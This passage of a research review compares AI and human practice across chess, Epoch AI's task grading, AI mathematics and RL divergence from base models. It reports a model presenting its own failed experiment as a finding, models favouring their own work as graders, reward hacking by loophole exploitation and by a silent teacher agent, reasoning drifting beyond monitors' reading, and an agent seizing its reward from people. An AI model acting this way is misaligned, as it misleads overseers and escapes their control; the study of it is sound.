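Others complained that Allie blundered late in the game, and that it sometimes thought for a long time when only one move made sense. Zhang and colleagues note that everyone knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced these opinions. They also note that Allie predicts human moves more accurately as a game goes on, especially in the last few turns, which seems to contradict the complaint about late blunders.

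Both could be true. Late in a game there are often few sensible moves, so most moves are easy to predict, but a single blunder can decide the result. One blunder in 40 moves lowers a match rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. Some versions of Allie also chose their moves at random according to the predicted probabilities, so they occasionally played low-probability moves, which move-matching accuracy would never detect.

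The game results partly support the players' judgments. Search had barely changed Allie's match rate, but against opponents rated around 2500, search that adapted to the expected thinking time raised Allie's performance rating from 2136 to 2528. Zhang and colleagues report that the versions without search lost pieces in ways that strong players do not.

The complaint about thinking time is similar. Allie's predicted times were shorter than people's overall, but opponents noticed the positions where it took too long. People can notice the few cases where no human would act that way, even when the average is close to the human one or off in the opposite direction.

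Zhang and colleagues recommend a proper Turing test, in which opponents don't know whether they face Allie or a person of similar rating, to find out how much the players were affected by knowing who they were playing. It would also be useful to ask those opponents at which move they became suspicious. Researchers could then check the surprisal of that move under a human predictor, to see whether the moves that make people suspicious are also those to which the predictor gives a low probability.

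### Grading research at Epoch AI

Open-ended work has no equivalent of a game's legal moves, so researchers who study it rely much more on judgment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in the October version, ranging from designing graphics to writing short research articles.

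In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score work by the share of rubric items it meets. The rubric lists the items on which Epoch would evaluate an employee, and a score of 100% means Epoch would be willing to hand over the task. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected their work or sent it back for revision.

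GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. A person can notice both problems, which a program that counted commands or edits would probably have missed.

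Neither example proves a departure from human practice. Inexperienced researchers also mistake a fault in their experiment for a result, and plenty of people make crowded charts. The rubric describes what Epoch wants from its staff, which is narrower than what people do. Grading a mix of work from employees, new recruits and models, without knowing who produced each piece, would show which faults are specific to the models.

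*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covered a newer set of six models, again graded by hand. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the result depends partly on whose work sets the standard.

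On the research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These observations come closer to describing style than the scores do. Reusing existing ideas keeps work too close to what people have already done, so a model can get a low grade while departing little from human practice. Relying on first attempts could be a larger departure if human researchers usually discard their early ideas. This could be measured by counting how many approaches employees and models each try before settling on one.

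Other evidence on the originality of models is mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. This result fits the finding that models reuse ideas, but original ideas that didn't work could also produce such a score.

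*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of one leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Judging the two separately is more informative than giving one overall grade. But a comparison with one scholar can't show whether a model's questions differ from those of political scientists in general.

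Grading by hand takes a lot of staff time. Models could do it instead, but Hong reports that models preferred their own output to better human work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model that favours its own kind of work would be a particularly bad judge of departure from human practice, since it could treat machine habits as the norm.

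### Counting counterexamples in mathematics

Mathematics has a large sample of AI work and a long human record to compare it with. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Many people expected AI to be best at finding counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim, because a computer can search far more cases than a person can. For example, an odd perfect number would refute the claim that every perfect number is even.

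Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. In December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, compared AI and human results on a list of open problems ranked by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The two AI figures agree, but they aren't independent, since djbinder's sample presumably includes many of OpenAI's results.

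This is good evidence against the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples, but it doesn't show that AI is less inclined than people to look for them. Even with 150 results on each side, a difference of 5 percentage points or more would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

Sorting results in this way is also a very coarse measure of style, because the answer depends largely on the problem. If a quarter of the conjectures on a list are false, a solver that is equally good at proofs and refutations will produce refutations a quarter of the time, whatever its methods. How the problems are chosen also affects the results. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, while mathematicians choose theirs one at a time, often because they think they know how to make progress.

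Two counterexamples can also share only their logical form. One may come from checking millions of cases by computer, and another from a new theory that shows where to look. Researchers could make a finer comparison by classifying the methods in each proof, or by asking experts who don't know its origin which earlier work it resembles.

The labels "AI" and "human" are also becoming hard to apply. djbinder notes that people produced some of the recent solutions with heavy AI assistance, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found while working with Claude. People also learn from AI, as Go players did.

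### How mathematicians describe the proofs

Experts' comments on individual proofs are much more detailed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer found this trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative".

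People already used this trick, so the model departed from human practice in where it applied the trick, much as AlphaZero did with its bishop manoeuvre. The verdict also depends on the judge, since a mathematician who had never seen the trick might have thought that no person would come up with it. Judging one such proof properly would take several specialists from different fields.

OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions differs from earlier attempts in its overall plan. The problem asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. Leech and colleagues explain that the version for fractions stayed open because nobody could find a formula of the right kind to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions. The model's proof does not use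 such a formula.

An expert can see at once that the proof takes a different approach, which comparing individual lines would not reveal. But any solution to an old problem has to differ from the attempts that failed. The fair comparison is with human proofs that solved problems of similar age, and those often take an unexpected route too.

Experts can also reach different verdicts on one proof, depending on whether they are judging the theorem or the methods. OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis several weeks before Alpöge proved the full one. The number theorist Frank Calegari called the weaker form a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". On the originality of the methods, however, Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much", followed by a question mark. The 199-page paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting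 primes and similar numbers, but presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

Most of these opinions came within days of the release, before anyone could have read the papers closely. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, told Proofs and Prompts that the write-ups seemed to "vary wildly in quality" and that checking and digesting them would take months. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) likewise describes "clever new ideas" that mathematicians had yet to understand. Readers could also mistake poor writing for an alien argument, or miss a strange argument because it was written well.

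For most of the results, judges can't see how the model found the proof. Leech and colleagues report that only ten results came with the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts. A finished paper may be close to human practice even if the model's search was nothing like a person's, and the reverse is also possible.

Sometimes a proof is too long to judge. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in four pages, but Pagel notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that the formal version runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without a break. The computer check establishes that the proof is correct, but no reader can compare all of it with how people reason.

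How mathematicians use a proof may indicate its distance from human practice better than their first impressions do. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in the plane that had been open since 1946. Within a week, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers had adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture. They could hardly have done so without understanding the technique, so it was probably not far from what specialists already knew. How long people take to use an AI's idea is a rough measure of its distance from human practice, although that time also depends on how many people try.

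## How far reinforcement learning moves a language model from its base model

Researchers can measure how far reinforcement learning has moved a language model from its base model without collecting any human work, because both models give a probability to every possible next token. The comparison takes only computing time, whereas experts may need months to judge a long proof. Researchers have mostly studied training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer to a mathematics or coding problem and rewards the model only if the answer is correct.

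### Estimating the divergence from samples

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If the trained model q writes an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, one can score the same answer under the base model p and calculate

log ratio = Σ [ln q(yₜ | earlier text) − ln p(yₜ | earlier text)]

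The average of log p_trained − log p_base over many answers sampled from the trained model estimates KL(trained‖base). Sampling from the base model and reversing the subtraction estimates KL(base‖trained). Calculating either exactly is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different answers of 1,000 tokens.

Log ratios are noisy. Suppose that at some position the trained model picks one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while the base model picks each half the time. The log ratio there is 0.59 nats if the sampled answer contains the first token and −1.61 if it contains the second. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes an estimator that adds up, along the sampled answer, the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position, which here is 0.37 nats. This estimate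 is also correct on average and never has a higher variance. It takes little extra computation, because the models calculate all the probabilities anyway. Neither method accounts for what would have followed a choice that no sample contains, so both can easily miss most of a strange behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers.

Researchers report a trained model's divergence from its base either as a total over the whole answer or as an average per token, and the two can give opposite impressions. If a model diverges by 0.01 nats at every token, the total is 1 nat for an answer of 100 tokens and 100 nats for one of 10,000, but the average is the same. If another model diverges by 2 nats in the opening of its answers and not at all afterwards, its total is 2 nats at any length, while its average falls from 0.02 to 0.0002 nats as the answer grows from 100 tokens to 10,000. Reinforcement learning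 often makes answers longer or shorter, so either figure can change with little change in the choices a model makes.

In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues used total divergence from the starting model to gauge over-optimisation. This happens when a model trained on an imperfect reward keeps scoring higher on that reward while its answers get worse.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

Reinforcement learning often moves a model only a little from its base model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, attribute this to the model learning from its own answers. Suppose a model chooses A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%, and a program accepts B and C but rejects A. If the model keeps only its accepted answers, it will choose B 83% of the time and C 17%, a divergence of 1.20 nats from where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the smallest divergence possible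 for a policy that is always right. A model that imitates a teacher who always chooses C is also always right, but its divergence is 3.00 nats.

The smallest possible divergence on a given problem depends only on how often the starting model was right:

smallest KL(trained‖start) = −ln(starting success rate)

To succeed every time, a model that starts out succeeding one time in ten must move at least 2.3 nats from its base model, and one that starts out succeeding once in a million attempts must move at least 13.8 nats. These minimums don't depend on how long the answers are.

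Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying conditions, that the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models ends at this closest policy. They tested this by training a small Qwen model on science questions with four methods and no KL penalty. The two methods that trained on the model's own answers reached the same accuracy as the other two while diverging much less from the base model. Penalizing wrong answers as well made little difference.

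A model that stays close to its base model also forgets less of what it could do before. In a small image-recognition task, KL(base‖trained) on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in language models it explained 71%. The proof concerns the opposite direction, KL(trained‖base), but that explained nearly as much of the variation on the image task, at 93%.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting in most comparisons. Models trained by imitation forgot much less when they imitated their own recent answers, refreshed on each pass through the data. So reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its base model because the model learns from its own answers, and imitation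 training on such answers can have the same effect.

Of the policies that earn the reward, the theory describes the one closest to the starting model, which may not be the one the developers wanted. If the starting model sometimes exploits a loophole in a test, exploiting it every time could be a smaller change than learning to solve the problem. Even the closest successful policy can be far from the starting model if that model rarely succeeds.

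### Whether it goes beyond the base model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to solve problems its base model never would. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by letting models try each problem many times. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on olympiad-level mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

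| Training steps | Solved with 1 sample | Solved with 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate of a single attempt, but the base model solved more problems when both models had 256 attempts. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a set of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had also solved 19 of them.

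A model given many attempts at a problem may guess the correct answer, so Yue and colleagues checked the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but doesn't add new ones.

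Training can move a model far from its base without adding new solutions. If the base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 90%, the divergence on that problem must be at least 3.8 nats. Pass@k at large k measures whether the base model can ever solve a problem, but departure also depends on how often each model solves it.

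#### Evidence of new abilities

The best-known opposing result is from ProRL, a 2025 project that continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended what a model could solve on puzzles where the base model did poorly. But ProRL trained on a large mixture of problems, so it is hard to tell how the model acquired the new ability.

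Sun and colleagues therefore built their own families of puzzles. In one, adapted from a 2010 video game, the model programs a factory that sorts robots by the pattern of colours on a tape. They invented the programming syntax, so it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already had some training after pretraining. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

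Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because a model that never succeeds never receives a reward. Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved every test puzzle.

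The base model's failure in all 12,800 attempts is statistically compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1 in 4,300, so it doesn't prove that success was impossible. Even at that rate, solving every puzzle would require a divergence of at least 8.4 nats from the base model, averaged over the puzzles. Whether or not one calls the ability new, the trained model acts very differently from the base model.

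#### Why the reward matters

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of partial credit in a simpler setting. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When only the full quotation earned a reward, a model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. Clay and colleagues report that models can learn behaviour their base models almost never show if the reward also gives credit for partial progress.

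Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a related result for a simplified language model and call the limit the "base model barrier". If the reward depends only on the final answer, the number of attempts needed grows as the base model's chance of success shrinks. For an answer of 20 tokens with ten options each, a base model that does no better than guessing could need on the order of 10^20 attempts to find the right one. If training instead rewards each correct token as the model writes it, the number grows roughly with 20 × 10, or 200. These are worst cases for a model with one correct answer per problem, and real problems usually have many. But the result explains how Yue and colleagues, who rewarded only final answers, could see so little new behavior while Sun and colleagues saw a great deal.

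Yang (2026, *What Outcome RL Buys*) looked for new abilities in 20 released models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) trained with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. Yang compared each model with its starting model on physics and mathematics problems and split the change in score into three parts. Finishing is the gain from reaching an answer before the token limit. Reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain on problems the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the starting model's score on problems where the trained model failed in the same way.

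On the main physics set, with each model run at the token limit used in its own training, finishing added an average of 1.7 percentage points, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and found only five where the starting model was unable to do the physics. In most of the others, the starting model succeeded when given more attempts.

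Two of those five belong to ProRL v2, which succeeded ProRL and was trained for 3,000 steps. Its reach would rise to 6.7 points if one included problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes ran out of tokens on. Long training may therefore increase reach somewhat, although the number of training steps hardly predicted reach across the 16 models whose developers stated it.

Yang's starting models could already write long chains of reasoning, which many of the models had learned by imitating a stronger one, so the comparison can't measure how far the whole training process, from pretraining onwards, has moved them. All 20 are also small by current standards, so they may be a poor guide to the much larger models that have proved open conjectures.

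### What low perplexity hides

Yue and colleagues also measured how unusual the trained model's answers are under its base model. They chose two AIME problems and had each model answer each problem 16 times. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own answers. They take this as evidence that the base model could easily have written the trained model's answers.

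Two problems are a very small sample, and the trained model's answers would also have low perplexity under the base model because reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy. The average surprisal of those answers under the base model is KL(trained‖base) plus the trained model's entropy, so a drop in entropy can offset divergence from the base. On one set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues measured an entropy of about 0.47 per token for the base model and 0.22 for the trained model. If these figures are in nats, the trained model could diverge from its base by 0.25 nats per token, or 250 nats over 1,000 tokens, and its answers would have the same perplexity as the base model's own.

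Averaging also hides rare but important choices. Suppose the base model's own answers to a problem have 1,000 tokens and an average surprisal of 0.3 nats. The table compares such an answer with three others in which a few tokens, each very unlikely under the base model, commit the answer to a different plan.

| Answer of 1,000 tokens | Average surprisal | Perplexity | Surprisal of the unlikely tokens |
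|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the base model | 0.300 | 1.35 | – |
| One token has probability 1 in 10,000 | 0.309 | 1.36 | 9.2 nats |
| Five tokens have probability 1 in 1,000 | 0.333 | 1.40 | 34.5 nats |
| Five such tokens, and the rest average 0.2 nats | 0.234 | 1.26 | 34.5 nats |

The single token in the second row is as improbable as AlphaGo's move 37, yet it raises perplexity by only 0.01. In the last row, the base model would make all five unlikely choices about once in 10^15 attempts, but the answer still has a lower perplexity than the base model's own answer because the rest of its text is more predictable.

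Real models do seem to change in only a few places. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared base and trained models token by token along the trained model's answers. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. The remaining positions had a large effect on accuracy. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers gradually recovered the accuracy gained from training, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers removed that gain.

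At the positions that changed, training mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. This suggests that the extreme cases in the table are uncommon. However, Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum value, so if the trained model always produces a certain token, the score is almost the same whether the base model would have produced it one time in a thousand or one time in a billion.

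The largest changes tend to come at the start of an answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that the divergence between base and trained models peaked at the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. In Olmo-3-7B, an open model, reinforcement learning raised the probability of opening with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" from 14% to 65%.

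Wang and colleagues then gave the base model this opening without training it. Its accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Using "Alright," in the same way raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 72% to 87%. They found no such opening for a Llama model.

The change in how often Olmo uses its opening accounts for at least 0.68 nats of divergence. Answers that begin with this opening average 6,700 tokens, so the change adds only about 0.0001 nats to the average divergence per token. Researchers who looked only at that average would miss this change, which explains most of the gain in accuracy.

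A response's opening can also affect its safety. When Wang and colleagues gave the base model unsafe requests, 0.2% of its responses were harmful if they began with the opening that had helped in mathematics, compared with 42.4% if they began with "Okay" and a comma on the same line. A safety measure should therefore report the largest divergences and where they occur, as well as the total and average.

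### Reasoning text that drifts from ordinary English

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers read these chains for signs of bad intentions, which works only while the text means what it appears to mean. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes reasoning text that has become strange or illegible to people. A passage from OpenAI's GPT-5 includes the line "Ear illusions." between fragments of punctuation. Milder cases are just awkward, such as "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" for "Only owners can merge".

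Sullivan and Koller define drift as KL(people‖model), where "people" means the distribution of human language on the same prompts. They prove that this divergence cannot exceed a fixed limit under imitation learning, because the model must keep predicting the text it imitates. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer has no such limit, because a model that reasons in a private code gets the same reward as one that reasons in English if both give the same answers.

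This proof describes what the reward allows, so it is compatible with the proof in *RL's Razor*, which describes where training tends to go. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, reinforcement learning caused more drift than imitation when the model had to learn something its base model couldn't do. In those cases, even the closest successful policy is far from the base model. Separate runs from the same model on the same data also drifted in different ways, so one model may not be able to interpret the reasoning of another trained on the same tasks.

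Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn, and suggest that keeping reasoning readable may therefore reduce performance. This is less worrying than it sounds, because much of the drift that the proof requires could come from being right more often, with every sentence still in plain English. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly as people do but is right 99.9% of the time. KL(people‖model) is then only 0.37 nats. It rises to 1.29 nats if the model makes one error in ten million answers, and becomes infinite if the model never errs. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established how much drift practical training requires.

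Better evidence of a tradeoff comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Its developers found that penalizing the mixing made the text more readable but lowered performance. Bilingual people also switch between languages, so the mixing itself may not depart from human practice.

Sullivan and Koller's definition can't be used to score a real model, because nobody can calculate the full distribution of human language. Researchers can count particular habits instead. Wang and colleagues looked for phrases in which Olmo checks its own work, such as "let me double-check". These appeared in 97% of the 2,000 responses that began with "Okay" and in 5% of the 2,000 that began with "To". In Yang's own training run, reinforcement learning halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" per derivation. Both counts show large changes within ordinary English,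 but neither has a human baseline, and students asked to write down every thought while solving a problem might also write "wait" often.

### Synthetic text in base models

Comparing a trained model with its base model measures departure from human practice only to the extent that the base model reflects what people do. Base models are still useful stand-ins for people, since Binz and colleagues found that they predict people's choices in psychology experiments better than the models developers make from them do. However, developers now include text written by other models in pretraining, especially in a late stage called mid-training. In Olmo's mid-training data, 83% of the machine-written chains of reasoning begin with "Okay", so the opening that reinforcement learning favoured was already common in text from other models.

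Wang and colleagues tested how much this data matters by editing it and repeating part of the training. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout, and the model's accuracy when its answers began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. It still solved problems about as well when its answers began with "Okay", but the probability of it choosing "Okay" after the blank line fell from 15% to about 1 in 2 million.

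That edit raises the surprisal of "Okay" from 1.9 to 14.5 nats. A trained model that opens with this word would seem close to its base model in one case and very far from it in the other, even though its behaviour and human practice are the same in both. The difference comes entirely from the machine-written text that the base model was trained on.

Researchers could run this experiment because Olmo's developers released its training data. Without such data, they can't tell which of a base model's habits came from people. Even a base model trained only on human writing would be an imperfect reference, because a policy that stays close to it isn't necessarily close to the people it imitates. But using such a model as the reference would at least avoid mistaking habits learned from machine-written text for human ones.

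## Why staying close to the base model can still mean leaving human practice

When developers penalise divergence during reinforcement learning, they usually penalise KL(agent‖base), where the base model imitates people. Cohen and colleagues prove that keeping an agent close to the base model doesn't guarantee that it stays close to people, even when the base model is close to them. They argue that this gap becomes dangerous as agents grow more capable.

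### The missing triangle inequality

If Ann lives within a mile of Bob, and Bob within a mile of Carol, then Ann lives within two miles of Carol. This is the triangle inequality, and KL divergence doesn't obey it.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin example. Suppose people never choose heads. An imitator that has only seen tails can't rule heads out, so it gives heads a probability of 5%. KL(people‖imitator) is then −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, which makes it a good imitator by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL(agent‖imitator) of zero. But it chooses heads 5% of the time, which people never do, so KL(agent‖people) is infinite. The same is true for any probability of heads above zero.

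An agent rewarded for heads can choose heads every time, even if the imitator gives heads only a 5% chance. For a single choice, the agent's KL divergence from the imitator is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Over 100 choices, the total depends on how the imitator assigns that 5%. If it gives heads an independent 5% chance each time, the total is 300 nats. If it instead gives a 5% chance that people always choose heads and a 95% chance that they never do, the total is only 3.0 nats, because after the first heads it predicts heads with certainty.

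A long record of people choosing tails would normally rule out the idea that they always choose heads. The main theorem concerns situations where such a record can't rule that idea out.

### What an ideal imitator can't rule out

The theorem is about an ideal imitator that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how people act. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so simpler hypotheses count for more. A program gains weight when it predicts people well. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions, a method called Solomonoff induction.

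Take any program that predicts people well. A slightly longer program could make the same predictions until some event E happens for the first time, and from then on predict whatever earns the most reward. Since E has never happened, both programs fit the human record equally well, and their relative weight stays where it started. So when E does happen, the imitator still gives some probability to reward-seeking behaviour, and an agent can adopt that behaviour at a limited cost:

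KL(agent‖imitator) < K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and U is the reward function. The target v can be any value below the best the agent could achieve, and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through plans. One bit is 0.69 nats. (Cohen and colleagues print a looser bound, but their proof gives this one.)

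The bound doesn't depend on how much human data the imitator has been trained on, how safely those people behaved, or how long the agent runs after E. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the agent's total penalty from then on would be at most 693 nats.

More human data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching the billionth step, for example, is an unprecedented event that takes very few bits to describe. The agent can also copy the imitator until such an event occurs, which uses none of its divergence budget.

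How much this matters for safety depends on what an agent must do to get a very high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get close to the maximum only by taking control of its reward away from people. A KL limit above the bound would allow that policy, even if no person had ever behaved that way. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make the problem worse. With a limit of 0.1, an agent could take the most rewarding action 10% of the time even if the reference policy perfectly imitated people who never take that action.

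### The teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. One copy of the model played a student, and the agent played the teacher. A separate program scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

The reference policy was Mixtral itself. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, because it either stopped the agent from learning or became negligible once the agent had found a high-reward strategy. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a hard limit into the agent, capping its total divergence at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

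The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for more of them. If a silent exchange took 10 tokens and a friendly one took 60, then 240 tokens would hold 24 silent exchanges worth 12 points, or four friendly ones worth at most 4. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more exchanges in. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small for that change, and it was only moderately successful at keeping the conversation silent.

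Most of the divergence from the base model came from the first few replies, because a language model assigns a higher probability to an empty reply once the transcript contains several. Suppose the first empty reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the base model, the second 1 in 5, and each later one 95%. Twenty empty replies would then add 6.9 + 1.6 + 0.9 = 9.4 nats, with nearly three-quarters of the total coming from the first.

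#### Distance from real teachers

Nobody can directly calculate how far the agent diverges from real teachers, but Cohen and colleagues offer a rough argument that the divergence exceeds the budget. An agent that always does something people do once in 22,026 (e^10) conversations diverges from them by at least 10 nats. They find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind Mixtral's training data.

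The conclusion is probably right, but the threshold of 22,026 applies only to an agent that is silent in every conversation. If the agent were silent in 90% of conversations, the divergence would exceed 10 nats only if real teachers were silent in fewer than about one in 96,000. If it were silent in 50%, teachers would have to be silent in fewer than about one in two billion. The argument is therefore less secure for the 10-nat agent, which was silent less reliably.

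Cohen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the more heavily optimised agent, with 95% margins of error.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

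These results show that training made the teacher worse and simpler. They don't measure departure from human practice, because neither question was about which transcript seemed more human, and none of the transcripts came from real teachers.

### Total budgets and per-token budgets

Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The 10-nat agent left about the same share of its replies empty as before, and the 20-nat agent left a larger share empty. Once an agent has used the divergence needed to establish silence, it can stay silent through a longer conversation.

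Per-token averages would be misleading here. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens allows 0.039 nats per token, the same as 10 nats over 256 tokens, but the agent with 20 nats can make a more drastic switch at the start. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence. This matters even more for agents that work for hours, because 0.039 nats per token adds up to 3,900 nats over 100,000 tokens.

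A low average divergence from the base model doesn't show that training used a strict KL penalty. In *Sparse but Critical*, the training method that left more than 83% of token positions almost unchanged used no KL penalty.

Even a total budget can allow very unusual behaviour if it limits only the average over many conversations. Under an average limit of 10 nats, an agent could spend half its conversations doing something its base model does in one conversation in a billion. A stricter rule would limit the log ratio in every conversation, which the teacher agent's per-token penalty was meant to do.

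### How far the argument applies to real models

Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, and real imitators may not stay as uncertain as it does in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found the opposite problem in simulated robots. Neural networks trained to imitate experts became overconfident in situations the experts had never visited. The KL penalty then became very large when the agent departed from the imitator's prediction, even though that prediction could be poor. The agent learned faster with imitators that became less certain away from the expert data, but by Cohen and colleagues' argument, that uncertainty also allows the agent to do things no expert would.

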